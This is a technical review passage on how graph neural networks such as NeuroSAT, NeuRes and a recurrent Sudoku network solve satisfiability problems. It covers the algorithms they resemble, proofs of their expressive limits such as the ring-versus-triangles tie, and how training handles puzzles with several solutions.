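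NeuroSAT has enough dimensions to do the same, but it may make little use of them. Shoham and colleagues found that a single direction accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in its literal vectors, which would suit a method with one number per variable. However, their figure is an average over 500 rounds, and in many of those the vectors are already in or near their final clusters. The share may be lower in the early rounds, when relations between undecided variables would matter most.

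Mojžíšek and colleagues favour the general view that the networks carry out a continuous relaxation of MaxSAT. Their main evidence is that the number of violated clauses falls quickly and then slowly, as is typical of such methods, and that two clusters gradually form. They suggest that each round of their network is a small step uphill on a sphere, since their version scales every vector to length 1 after each update. They hope to derive the update equations from an explicit objective but have not done so yet. Most of their results come from variants trained on assignments, not from the original NeuroSAT.

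Mojžíšek and colleagues also extended their network to a diffusion model, which learns to restore a solution after some of its truth values are randomly flipped. To solve a problem, the model starts from a random assignment, predicts a solution, draws a new, less random assignment from the prediction, and repeats. They note that this is the same as running their ordinary network and rounding its vectors to "true" or "false" at regular intervals.

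Frequent rounding reduces accuracy. Tests on formulas with 100 variables divided about 300 rounds into passes, with rounding between passes. Accuracy was 68.7 percent with fifteen passes of 20 rounds and 76.8 percent with six passes of 46 rounds. Half the formulas were unsatisfiable and automatically counted as correct, so the shares of satisfiable formulas solved were about 37 and 54 percent. Rounding erases everything in a vector except the truth value. The drop in accuracy with more frequent rounding suggests that the vectors hold other useful information, such as how certain a value is, which takes several rounds to rebuild.

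Combining the diffusion version with unit propagation helped more on larger formulas than on small ones. With 100 variables, accuracy rose from 73.4 to 83.7 percent, or from about 47 to 67 percent of the satisfiable formulas. With 200 variables, it rose from 58.0 to 67.5 percent, or from about 16 to 35 percent of the satisfiable formulas. As before, some of the gain may come from retries. But unit propagation should help if the network runs a relaxation. When all but one of a clause's literals are probably false, a relaxation pushes the last one towards true but never fixes it there, and other clauses can push it the other way.

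### Support

Shoham and colleagues looked for the information that makes NeuroSAT change a particular variable, and the main concept they found was support. A variable supports a clause if its literal is the only true one in that clause. Flipping the variable would then violate the clause, so the more clauses a variable supports, the more clauses flipping it would violate.

Suppose that x1 is true and x2 is false in the example formula. Only x1 is true in (x1 ∨ x2), so x1 has a support of 1. The clause (¬x1 ∨ x2) is violated. Flipping x1 would satisfy it but violate the other clause. The variable x2 has a support of 0, and flipping it satisfies both clauses. In the resulting solution, x2 supports the second clause and x1 has a support of 0, which correctly identifies x1 as the variable that can still change freely.

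In NeuroSAT, a clause's position along the main direction of variation partly reflects whether exactly one of its literals is true. On random formulas with 3.75 to 4.25 clauses per variable, 89 percent of the clauses with a single true literal lay on the expected side of zero. On much sparser formulas, where few variables have any support, only 61 percent did. A literal's distance from zero grows with support. Most variables without support lie close to zero, where NeuroSAT changes values.

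The encoding of support is rough, because the typical distances for supports of 1, 2 and 3 overlap heavily (1.6 to 2.8, 2.4 to 3.0 and 2.6 to 3.2). It also gets worse when NeuroSAT fails. Among cases with a support of 1, 76 percent fell within their range in successful runs, compared with 60 percent in runs that ended near a solution and 43 percent in runs that ended far from one. A poor encoding could cause the failures, but whatever makes a run fail could also disturb the encoding.

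Some variables have the same value in every solution. On benchmark formulas with 100 variables, none of these lay in the zone between −2 and 2 when NeuroSAT succeeded, and at least one did whenever it failed. This follows largely from support, because such a variable must support at least one clause in every solution. Otherwise, flipping it would give another solution. Shoham and colleagues, however, treat the result as a further concept that the network has learned.

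They then rewrote NeuroSAT as a short conventional algorithm:

1. Start with the majority vote.
2. Compute the support of every variable, which takes up to 30 rounds in NeuroSAT.
3. In each later round, choose a variable at random, with a higher probability for variables with less support, and flip it.

Step 3 is a form of WalkSAT, a local search that picks a violated clause at random and flips one of its variables. This fits NeuroSAT's behavior after round 30, when fewer than two variables change per round on average. Before that, dozens can change in a round while the assignment gets closer to a solution. Shoham and colleagues make no claim about what guides those earlier changes, so the algorithm does not cover the part of the run in which most values change.

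Using support to choose which variables to flip made WalkSAT converge about 1.5 times as fast on formulas with 1,500 variables. NeuroSAT still needed fewer rounds than any version of WalkSAT in the comparison. Support is clearly useful for solving formulas, but the experiment changed only WalkSAT, so it doesn't show whether NeuroSAT uses support.

### One product in several algorithms

Most of these accounts share a quantity, calculated for a literal in a clause by multiplying together how false each of the clause's other literals is. The algorithms differ in what "how false" means and in how they use the product.

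| Algorithm | How false the other literals are | Use of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Unit propagation | 1 if deduced to be false, otherwise 0 | At 1, the literal becomes true for good |
| Belief propagation | Estimated share of solutions | The closer to 1, the less likely the literal is to be false |
| Survey propagation | Estimated share of clusters that force them to be false | The message itself |
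| MaxSAT relaxation with numbers | Current probability of being false | How strongly the clause pushes the literal towards true |
| Support | 1 if false in the current assignment, otherwise 0 | At 1, a true literal supports the clause |

When the assignment is complete and x is true, the total push towards keeping x true in the MaxSAT relaxation is x's support minus the number of violated clauses that contain ¬x. This equals the net loss of satisfied clauses from flipping x, which GSAT uses to choose its flips. Support, local search and the MaxSAT relaxation are therefore compatible explanations. The relaxation describes what improves over the whole run, while support describes the local information that makes a single variable stay or change.

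Belief and survey propagation are competing explanations because their numbers describe all solutions or clusters of solutions at once, whereas support depends on one current assignment. A researcher could test which explanation fits better on formulas with 40 variables, which are small enough to list every solution. If the network approximates belief propagation, its literal vectors halfway through a run should match the share of solutions in which each literal is true more closely than they match support under the decoded assignment. The reverse should hold if the network improves a single candidate assignment. No one seems to have made this comparison.

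The first round can't show which algorithm NeuroSAT resembles. On formulas with three literals per clause, NeuroSAT starts from the majority vote, which favours each variable's more frequent sign. Belief propagation with equal starting beliefs favours the same sign after one round, and so does the first step of the relaxation from p = 0.5.

NeuroSAT's design suits computing support somewhat better than it suits belief propagation. In belief propagation, a clause sends each variable a different message, which leaves out that variable's own contribution. A NeuroSAT clause sends the same message to all its literals, which is enough to compute support. If the clause's vector shows that exactly one of its literals is true, a true literal that receives the message must be the one supporting the clause. The clause vectors do reflect the number of true literals. The Sudoku network computes a separate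 message for each neighbour from both cells' states, so it could imitate belief propagation more easily.

### Resemblance and intervention

Nearly all the evidence so far is that a network's numbers resemble those of a known algorithm. Stronger evidence would come from changing something and checking whether the network responds as the comparison with that algorithm predicts. The comparison between the Sudoku network and belief propagation rests only on the network's design and success rate.

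Shoham and colleagues added a single clause to NeuroSAT's input formula that made it unsatisfiable, and the three variables in that clause moved into the zone near zero. This fits their account, but a relaxation would do much the same, because a newly violated clause pushes each of its variables towards the opposite value and makes all three less certain.

They also trained a network with 91 percent fewer parameters to reproduce a compressed form of NeuroSAT's vectors, and it encoded support in the same way. They write that it was just as accurate, but their appendix shows it solved 16 percent of the random formulas at 4.25 clauses per variable, compared with NeuroSAT's 43 percent. A network that copies NeuroSAT's vectors will also copy the support they contain, whether or not NeuroSAT relies on it.

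Hůla and Mojžíšek also ran interventions, fixing variables between runs, changing the training loss or rounding the vectors. Their experiments show what improves or harms performance, but most of these effects would be expected whether the network resembled a semidefinite relaxation, a simpler relaxation or a local search with memory.

None of these studies tests an account by editing a literal's vector mid-run. Such a test matters because, in an earlier experiment, Rodrigues and Kang removed information they could read from another network, and this did no special harm. Support in NeuroSAT could likewise be easy to read but unnecessary to the network.

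One could test this by moving the vector of a variable with a lot of support into the zone between −2 and 2, leaving all other vectors unchanged. If a low value in that zone makes NeuroSAT flip a variable, the edited variable should flip more often in the next few rounds than an unedited one with the same support. If NeuroSAT recomputes support from the clauses in each round, the vector should return to its old position without a flip. If nothing changes except the edited number, that would mean the network's decisions depend on some other part of the vector.

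## What can a complete solver do that these networks cannot?

A solver is complete if, given enough time, it finds a solution or proves that none exists. Backtracking search is complete, but neither network is. A mathematical proof shows that NeuroSAT must give the same answer for some pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and the other unsatisfiable, whatever it has learned. Other weaknesses are known only from experiments, and researchers have reduced several of them by changing the training or adding a conventional program.

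### A ring and two triangles

Take six variables and require six pairs of them to differ. Each requirement takes two clauses. For x1 ≠ x2, they are (x1 ∨ x2) and (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2). The six pairs can form a ring or two triangles:

- Ring: x1 ≠ x2, x2 ≠ x3, x3 ≠ x4, x4 ≠ x5, x5 ≠ x6, x6 ≠ x1
- Triangles: x1 ≠ x2, x2 ≠ x3, x3 ≠ x1, x4 ≠ x5, x5 ≠ x6, x6 ≠ x4

The ring has two solutions, in which true and false alternate. The triangles have none, because three variables with only two possible values can't all differ.

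Unit propagation can't start on either formula, but one guess is enough for the ring. If the solver sets x1 to true, x2 and x6 must be false, so x3 and x5 must be true, and x4 must be false. All twelve clauses then hold. In the triangles, the same guess makes x2 and x3 false, which violates (x2 ∨ x3). Setting x1 to false makes x2 and x3 true, which violates (¬x2 ∨ ¬x3). These two contradictions prove that the formula is unsatisfiable.

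NeuroSAT can't tell the two formulas apart. In both of them, every literal occurs in exactly two clauses and every clause contains exactly two literals. A short induction on the rounds shows that all literals in both formulas always have the same vector:

1. At the start, every literal has the vector Linit, every clause has Cinit, and the LSTM memories are zero.
2. Suppose that after some round all the literals share one vector ℓ, all the clauses share another, and their memories match too. In the next round, every clause receives the message 2 · Lmsg(ℓ). All clauses apply the same function to the same numbers, so they share a new vector c.
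3. Every literal then receives 2 · Cmsg(c) from its clauses and ℓ from its negation. All literals therefore share a new vector as well.

The literal votes are equal, so their mean is the same for both formulas, and NeuroSAT is wrong about one of them. It also can't output the ring's solution. The clustering decoder groups variables by the difference between the vectors of xᵢ and ¬xᵢ, which is zero for all six. It therefore puts them all in one group and tries "all true" and "all false", each of which violates six of the twelve clauses. More training or more rounds wouldn't help, because the proof holds for any parameters and any number of rounds.

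### Random starting vectors as a remedy

Giving each literal a different random vector at the start removes the tie. A network could then settle on one of the ring's two solutions, although it would still have to coordinate all six variables. Suppose the random numbers initially favour true, false, true, true, false, true. The pairs (x3, x4) and (x6, x1) break the rule. Flipping x4 fixes (x3, x4) but breaks (x4, x5), and flipping x5 fixes that pair but breaks (x5, x6). Flipping x6 then fixes both remaining pairs. A local search can solve the ring this way, but it has to accept two flips that don't reduce the number of violated clauses.

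Random starts can't settle the triangles in the same way. Each triangle always contains at least one pair of equal values, so a local search continues until someone stops it. Its failure to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists.

The earlier finding that random starts barely change the scores on benchmark formulas suggests that ties like these are uncommon there.

### How common are such ties?

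*On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies this question with the Weisfeiler-Leman test, an older method for comparing graphs. The test starts by giving all nodes of the same kind the same colour. In each round, it separates two nodes of the same colour if their neighbours are coloured differently, and it stops when no colour splits further. If a message-passing network starts all nodes of the same kind with the same vector, it always gives the same vector to two nodes with the same final colour.

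The ring and the triangles belong to a large family of formulas on which this test fails. Peltonen and Wattenhofer consider formulas in which every clause has three literals and every literal occurs in three clauses. The test can't distinguish any two such formulas that have the same number of variables. They also prove that deciding satisfiability for these formulas is NP-complete.

More elaborate networks pass messages between groups of nodes, and a stronger version of the test colours groups of k nodes. The paper's main theorem shows that, for any k, there is a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one that even this stronger test can't tell apart. The clauses in these formulas have at most three literals, and the number of variables grows only in proportion to k.

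A solution to one of these formulas gives every edge of a connected graph a direction, so that an even number of edges leaves each node. Every edge leaves exactly one node, so the counts of outgoing edges add up to the number of edges in the graph. If that total is odd, the counts can't all be even, and no solution exists. If it is even, a solution can be found by starting with any directions and repeatedly reversing every edge on a path between two nodes with odd counts, until no odd counts are left. Each reversal makes both counts even and doesn't change whether the other counts are odd or even.

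To make the second formula, Peltonen and Wattenhofer twist one edge so that it must leave both of its nodes or neither. This changes the total by one, and exactly one of the two formulas is satisfiable. The formulas look the same around any single node, and only a count over the whole graph distinguishes them.

One guess breaks the tie in the ring, but these formulas can remain indistinguishable after many guesses. If the test on groups of k nodes can't distinguish two formulas, then for any assignment to at most ⌊k/2⌋ − 1 variables of one, there is a corresponding assignment to the other after which the ordinary test still can't distinguish the two. For k = 20, this holds for up to nine variables. A network that sets variables one at a time and evaluates the remaining formula after each choice would therefore get no reliable signal until it had made many choices.

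A complete solver eventually gives the right answer for both formulas, but it may take a long time. Peltonen and Wattenhofer point out that their construction resembles the Tseitin formulas, which are known to be hard for resolution. Resolution is the rule the clause-learning solver used to combine C6 with C1 in the earlier example.

A formula can also be hard to solve but easy to tell apart from others. Satisfiability remains NP-complete for formulas whose graph can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing edges, yet the test on groups of four nodes distinguishes all of these. The proofs about ties therefore concern something other than the difficulty of satisfiability.

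Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that the ordinary test usually succeeds on random formulas. For one particular way of generating formulas with n literals, it identifies a formula with probability at least 1 − n^(−1/7) once n is large enough. This guarantee reaches 90 percent only at ten million literals, so it is weak at practical sizes, and their experiments are more informative.

They took satisfiable formulas, ran the colouring, and added clauses that force literals of the same colour to have the same truth value. They then used a conventional solver to check whether each formula was still satisfiable. If it wasn't, no network that gives its nodes identical starting values can output a solution to the original formula. If it was, such a network can distinguish the literals well enough to output a solution, but it might still fail to learn how.

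Random formulas with three literals per clause all passed, usually after three rounds of colouring. The largest had about 5,000 variables. Each NeuroSAT round covers two rounds of colouring, because it carries information from literals to clauses and back. So ties probably don't explain NeuroSAT's failures on such formulas.

The network failed on a few formulas about graphs, including 2.0 percent of those for finding a clique. Two nodes might both be connected to every member of the same group but not to each other. They look identical to the network, so it has to include both in the clique or neither, but a solution may need exactly one.

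The results were very different on formulas from the international solver competitions of 2020 to 2025. Of the 448 that Peltonen and Wattenhofer evaluated, only 234 passed, and another 72 reached the one-hour time limit. In scheduling, 28 of 35 formulas failed. All eleven in a family of multiplier circuits also failed, but the three Tseitin formulas in the sample passed. Competition organisers look for hard formulas, and some are deliberately very regular, so the overall failure rate may not hold for industrial formulas in general. The failures do show that tests on random formulas can miss this limit.

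### Ties in Sudoku

The Sudoku network doesn't need its row and column inputs, although it could use them to break ties. Palm and colleagues measured 96.7 percent accuracy on the 17-clue puzzles with both inputs set to zero, and 96.6 percent with them. Without these inputs, all open cells start alike and differ only in the clues around them.

An exact symmetry does no harm in a well-posed puzzle. Suppose you can rearrange the cells so that cell A takes the place of cell B while all clues and all pairs of neighbours stay the same. Rearranging the solution in the same way also gives a valid solution. The puzzle has only one solution, so A and B must hold the same digit, and a network is right to give them the same output. This argument doesn't cover every case, because the ring and the triangles show that nodes can also look alike without such a symmetry. But the 96.7 percent suggests that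 harmful ties are rare in these puzzles.

### Puzzles with several solutions

If a puzzle has several solutions, a backtracking solver finds one by guessing. Suppose a Sudoku is complete except for four cells, r1c1, r1c4, r2c1 and r2c4, each of which can hold 4 or 7, so there are two solutions. If the solver puts 4 in r1c1, propagation gives 7 in r1c4 and r2c1, and 4 in r2c4.

The Sudoku network outputs separate probabilities for each cell. It can give 4 and 7 a probability of 0.5 each in all four cells, but these probabilities don't record which digits belong together. Picking a digit independently for each cell would produce a valid grid only two times in sixteen. To output a solution, the network has to give the digits from one of the two valid grids the higher probability in all four cells.

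Training can discourage a network from settling on one solution when a puzzle has several. Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* with two yes-or-no outputs, exactly one of which must be "yes". If training adds up the losses for both solutions, the loss for the first output is −log p − log(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability of "yes". This is lowest at p = 0.5. The second output also ends up at 0.5, so the network learns neither solution. Training on one arbitrarily chosen solution per puzzle has a similar effect over many similar puzzles, because the choice varies from puzzle to puzzle.

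In a preliminary test by Nandwani and colleagues, a published version of the recurrent relational network solved 96 percent of the puzzles with one solution, but less than 25 percent of those with several. They then built a dataset to compare training methods. They removed a clue from 17-clue puzzles, which always leaves more than one solution, and added 1 to 18 digits from the original solution, provided the puzzle still had more than one. They mixed these puzzles with an equal number of single-solution ones, giving 20,000 training and 10,000 test puzzles in total. The puzzles with several solutions had about 14 on average, of which the training data listed at most five.

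The table gives the average share of test puzzles solved over three training runs. Any valid solution counts.

| Training target | One solution | Several solutions |
|---|---|---|
| All listed solutions together | 87.85% | 9.13% |
| One arbitrary solution, fixed in advance | 87.53% | 13.65% |
| Only puzzles with a single solution | 89.19% | 66.39% |
| The listed solution with the lowest current loss | 88.25% | 76.93% |
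| A solution chosen by a second network (SelectR) | 88.69% | 81.73% |

Leaving out puzzles with several solutions worked much better than training on an arbitrary solution to each. It reached 66 percent, far above the published network's 25 percent. The paper's main text doesn't explain the difference.

Training on the solution with the lowest loss reinforces whichever solution is already closest to the network's output, so it can lock in a poor early choice. Mojžíšek and colleagues used nearly the same idea for formulas. SelectR's second network can select other targets, and training rewards it for choosing solutions whose digits the main network gets right.

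Blending is therefore mostly a result of how people train the network. Separate probabilities can't represent a choice between two whole grids, but a network that commits to one grid doesn't need to represent that choice. All methods, including SelectR, still did worse as the number of solutions grew. Nandwani and colleagues remark that such problems tend to be easier for classical solvers.

The row and column numbers might help here, although the network ignored them on puzzles with one solution. They would let it learn a tie-breaking rule, such as preferring the smaller digit in the leftmost cell. Nandwani and colleagues don't say whether their networks use them this way.

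### Proving that there is no solution

NeuroSAT has no procedure for proving a formula unsatisfiable. Selsam and colleagues write that when a formula is unsatisfiable, NeuroSAT keeps searching indefinitely and unsystematically for a solution. A backtracking solver's attempts also fail, but it keeps track of the cases it has ruled out, so it can stop when no cases remain.

NeuroUNSAT's perfect score came from an easier task, because every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. Selsam and colleagues generated each pair of formulas as follows:

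1. Take one of the three contradictions and negate a single literal so that its clauses become satisfiable.
2. Add random clauses until the whole formula becomes unsatisfiable.
3. Negate a literal in the last clause. This gives the satisfiable formula.
4. Put the original contradiction back in place of the altered one. This gives the unsatisfiable formula.

In one of the three contradictions, two pigeons must fit into one hole, and in another, three pigeons must fit into two holes, with no hole holding more than one pigeon. The smaller one has three clauses, (a), (b) and (¬a ∨ ¬b), and unit propagation refutes it immediately. The larger one has nine clauses and requires a guess. The third contradiction comes from a textbook by Donald Knuth.

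In the plotted runs, the network seems to check the altered contradiction in a satisfiable formula and rule it out because it isn't an exact match, as one would expect if the network had memorised the three patterns. A simple test would be to insert a contradiction absent from its training data, such as three variables that must all differ. Selsam and colleagues don't report such a test and don't expect the network to pass one.

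Chen and Yang (2019), in *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability*, attribute the difficulty to a general limitation: they argue that a network like NeuroSAT can't simulate backtracking search or clause learning. Complete solvers change the formula as they run, by deleting satisfied clauses or adding learned ones. The network works on the same graph in every round, so each literal always receives messages from the same clauses.

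The argument is weaker than it looks, because a clause's vector could include a mark meaning "already satisfied", and the network could learn to ignore messages from marked clauses. The graph would stay the same, but those clauses would no longer affect the computation. As noted earlier, the vectors may also have room for the record that backtracking needs. Learned clauses are a bigger problem, because they have no nodes in the graph and a solver can produce any number of them.

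Chen and Yang themselves use marks of this kind to argue that such a network can simulate WalkSAT. In their construction, literals start with random vectors, and a violated clause has a vector of zeros. In every round, the literals in violated clauses receive fresh random messages, and the literal with the largest message flips. NeuroSAT receives no new random numbers during a run, and it has no step that finds the largest message in the whole formula, since each literal receives messages only from its clauses and its negation. NeuroSAT would therefore have to be modified, not just trained, to match the construction.

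They state that they don't claim to have proved that graph networks cannot recognise unsatisfiability. The ring and the triangles do prove a narrower limit, which applies to networks that start every literal in the same state.

In one experiment, *Graph Neural Reasoning for 2-Quantified Boolean Formula Solvers* (2019) tested a graph network on formulas that are true if, for all values of some variables, there are values of the others that satisfy the clauses. The network had to reason about whether the formula left after setting some variables was unsatisfiable. It fitted its training data well but did only slightly better than chance on new formulas. This suggests that the network memorised its examples, but it doesn't rule out that another training setup would work.

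### A network that writes proofs

*Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability* (Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) presents NeuRes, a system that does add clauses during the run. It begins with message passing much like NeuroSAT's. The network then scores every pair of clauses, and the program applies resolution to the highest-scoring pair that allows it and adds the resulting clause to the graph. Another part of the network proposes truth values at the same time. The run ends when the program derives a clause with no literals, which proves the formula unsatisfiable, when a proposed assignment satisfies the formula, or when the run reaches a step limit.

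For one of the triangles, such a proof takes five steps:

1. (x1 ∨ x2) and (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3) give (x2 ∨ ¬x3).
2. This and (x2 ∨ x3) give (x2).
3. (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2) and (x1 ∨ x3) give (¬x2 ∨ x3).
4. This and (¬x2 ∨ ¬x3) give (¬x2).
5. (x2) and (¬x2) give the empty clause.

If NeuRes starts all literals alike, as NeuroSAT does, the clauses of the triangles all tie at first. But the program still has to pick a pair of clauses, and the new clause it derives from them makes the graph less regular, so the tie that stops NeuroSAT would not stop NeuRes.

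Ghanem and colleagues trained the network on 8,000 satisfiable and 8,000 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 40 variables, with solutions and proofs from a conventional solver. On test formulas with 40 variables, it found a solution for 96.8 percent of the satisfiable formulas and a proof for 99.6 percent of the unsatisfiable ones. It was allowed proofs up to four times as long as the conventional solver's. When the program carried out the five best-scoring steps at a time instead of one, it solved or refuted every test formula.

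The network has to take each new clause into account for this to work. In an experiment on unsatisfiable formulas only, a version that updated all the vectors after each new clause proved 95.2 percent of the formulas unsatisfiable, compared with 25.4 percent for a version that left the vectors of the original clauses unchanged. This supports the idea behind Chen and Yang's argument, that changing the graph during the run makes proofs easier, though their argument doesn't establish that a fixed graph makes proofs impossible.

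NeuRes isn't complete, because it can reach its limit without an answer. But any answer it gives is correct, since the program checks every solution and carries out every resolution step itself. Even a perfect choice of clauses wouldn't give short proofs for pigeonhole formulas with many pigeons, which are among the standard hard examples for resolution. Ghanem and colleagues say that NeuRes alone can't outperform industrial solvers.

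### Long chains of deductions

If a formula consists of the clause (x1) and a long chain of clauses (¬x1 ∨ x2), (¬x2 ∨ x3), (¬x3 ∨ x4) and so on, unit propagation sets every variable to true, one after another. Without (x1), setting every variable to false would also satisfy the formula.

NeuroSAT needs two rounds for each link. The clause (x1) first affects the vector of x1 in round 1. The flip operator passes the change to ¬x1 in round 2, and the next clause passes it to x2 in round 3. The change reaches x13 in round 25 and x14 in round 27. After the 26 rounds used in training, the vector of x14 is therefore the same with or without (x1), whatever the network's parameters, so it can't show whether x14 has to be true.

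However, a chain like this can be shortened. Combining (¬x1 ∨ x2) with (¬x2 ∨ x3) gives (¬x1 ∨ x3), which skips x2. A program that combines all neighbouring clauses at once can double the number of links each clause spans in every round, so it needs only ten rounds for a chain of 1,024 links. Chains of clauses with more literals are harder to shorten this way, because a new value can depend on several earlier ones.

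In 1990, Simon Kasif proved in *On the Parallel Complexity of Discrete Relaxation in Constraint Satisfaction Networks* that arc consistency is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input size, and P-complete problems are among the hardest of these to speed up with parallel processors. If a reasonable number of processors could always reach arc consistency in very few rounds, they could also solve every problem in P in very few rounds. Most computer scientists doubt that such a shortcut exists, but nobody has disproved it.

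Peltonen and Wattenhofer cite a result by Martin Grohe that graph networks with a fixed number of message-passing rounds can decide only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Unless such circuits can solve every problem in P, no network with a fixed number of rounds can carry out arc consistency correctly on problems of every size, even if all the nodes in the graph are close together.

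This limit disappears if the number of rounds grows with the problem. A solver that applies all current deductions at once needs at most one round for each value it deletes. NeuroSAT can run for hundreds of rounds, so Kasif's theorem doesn't prevent it from learning unit propagation. The theorem also doesn't apply to ordinary Sudoku, because its size is fixed at 81 cells.

Classical solvers face the same obstacle when they run in parallel. A thousand processors could each examine a different clause of the chain, but with ordinary unit propagation, nearly all of them would be waiting for the previous value. A solver's advantage is that it continues until nothing changes, while a network usually runs for a number of rounds chosen in advance.

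### Checking instead of deducing

A network can sometimes avoid a long chain of deductions by guessing the result. In a Sudoku, it might favour the correct digit in a cell long before any valid deduction fixes it. Such a step is unsound, but the final grid can still be correct, and checking it takes one pass over the clues and the 27 rows, columns and boxes. If a well-posed puzzle's grid passes, it is the solution, however the network found it. For a formula, the check is that every clause contains a true literal.

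With this check, unsound steps can leave a satisfiable problem unsolved, but they can't make anyone accept a wrong solution. The check would also catch NeuroSAT's false "satisfiable" verdicts, because no assignment for an unsatisfiable formula can pass. Its false "unsatisfiable" verdicts are harder to catch, because they come with no proof to check.
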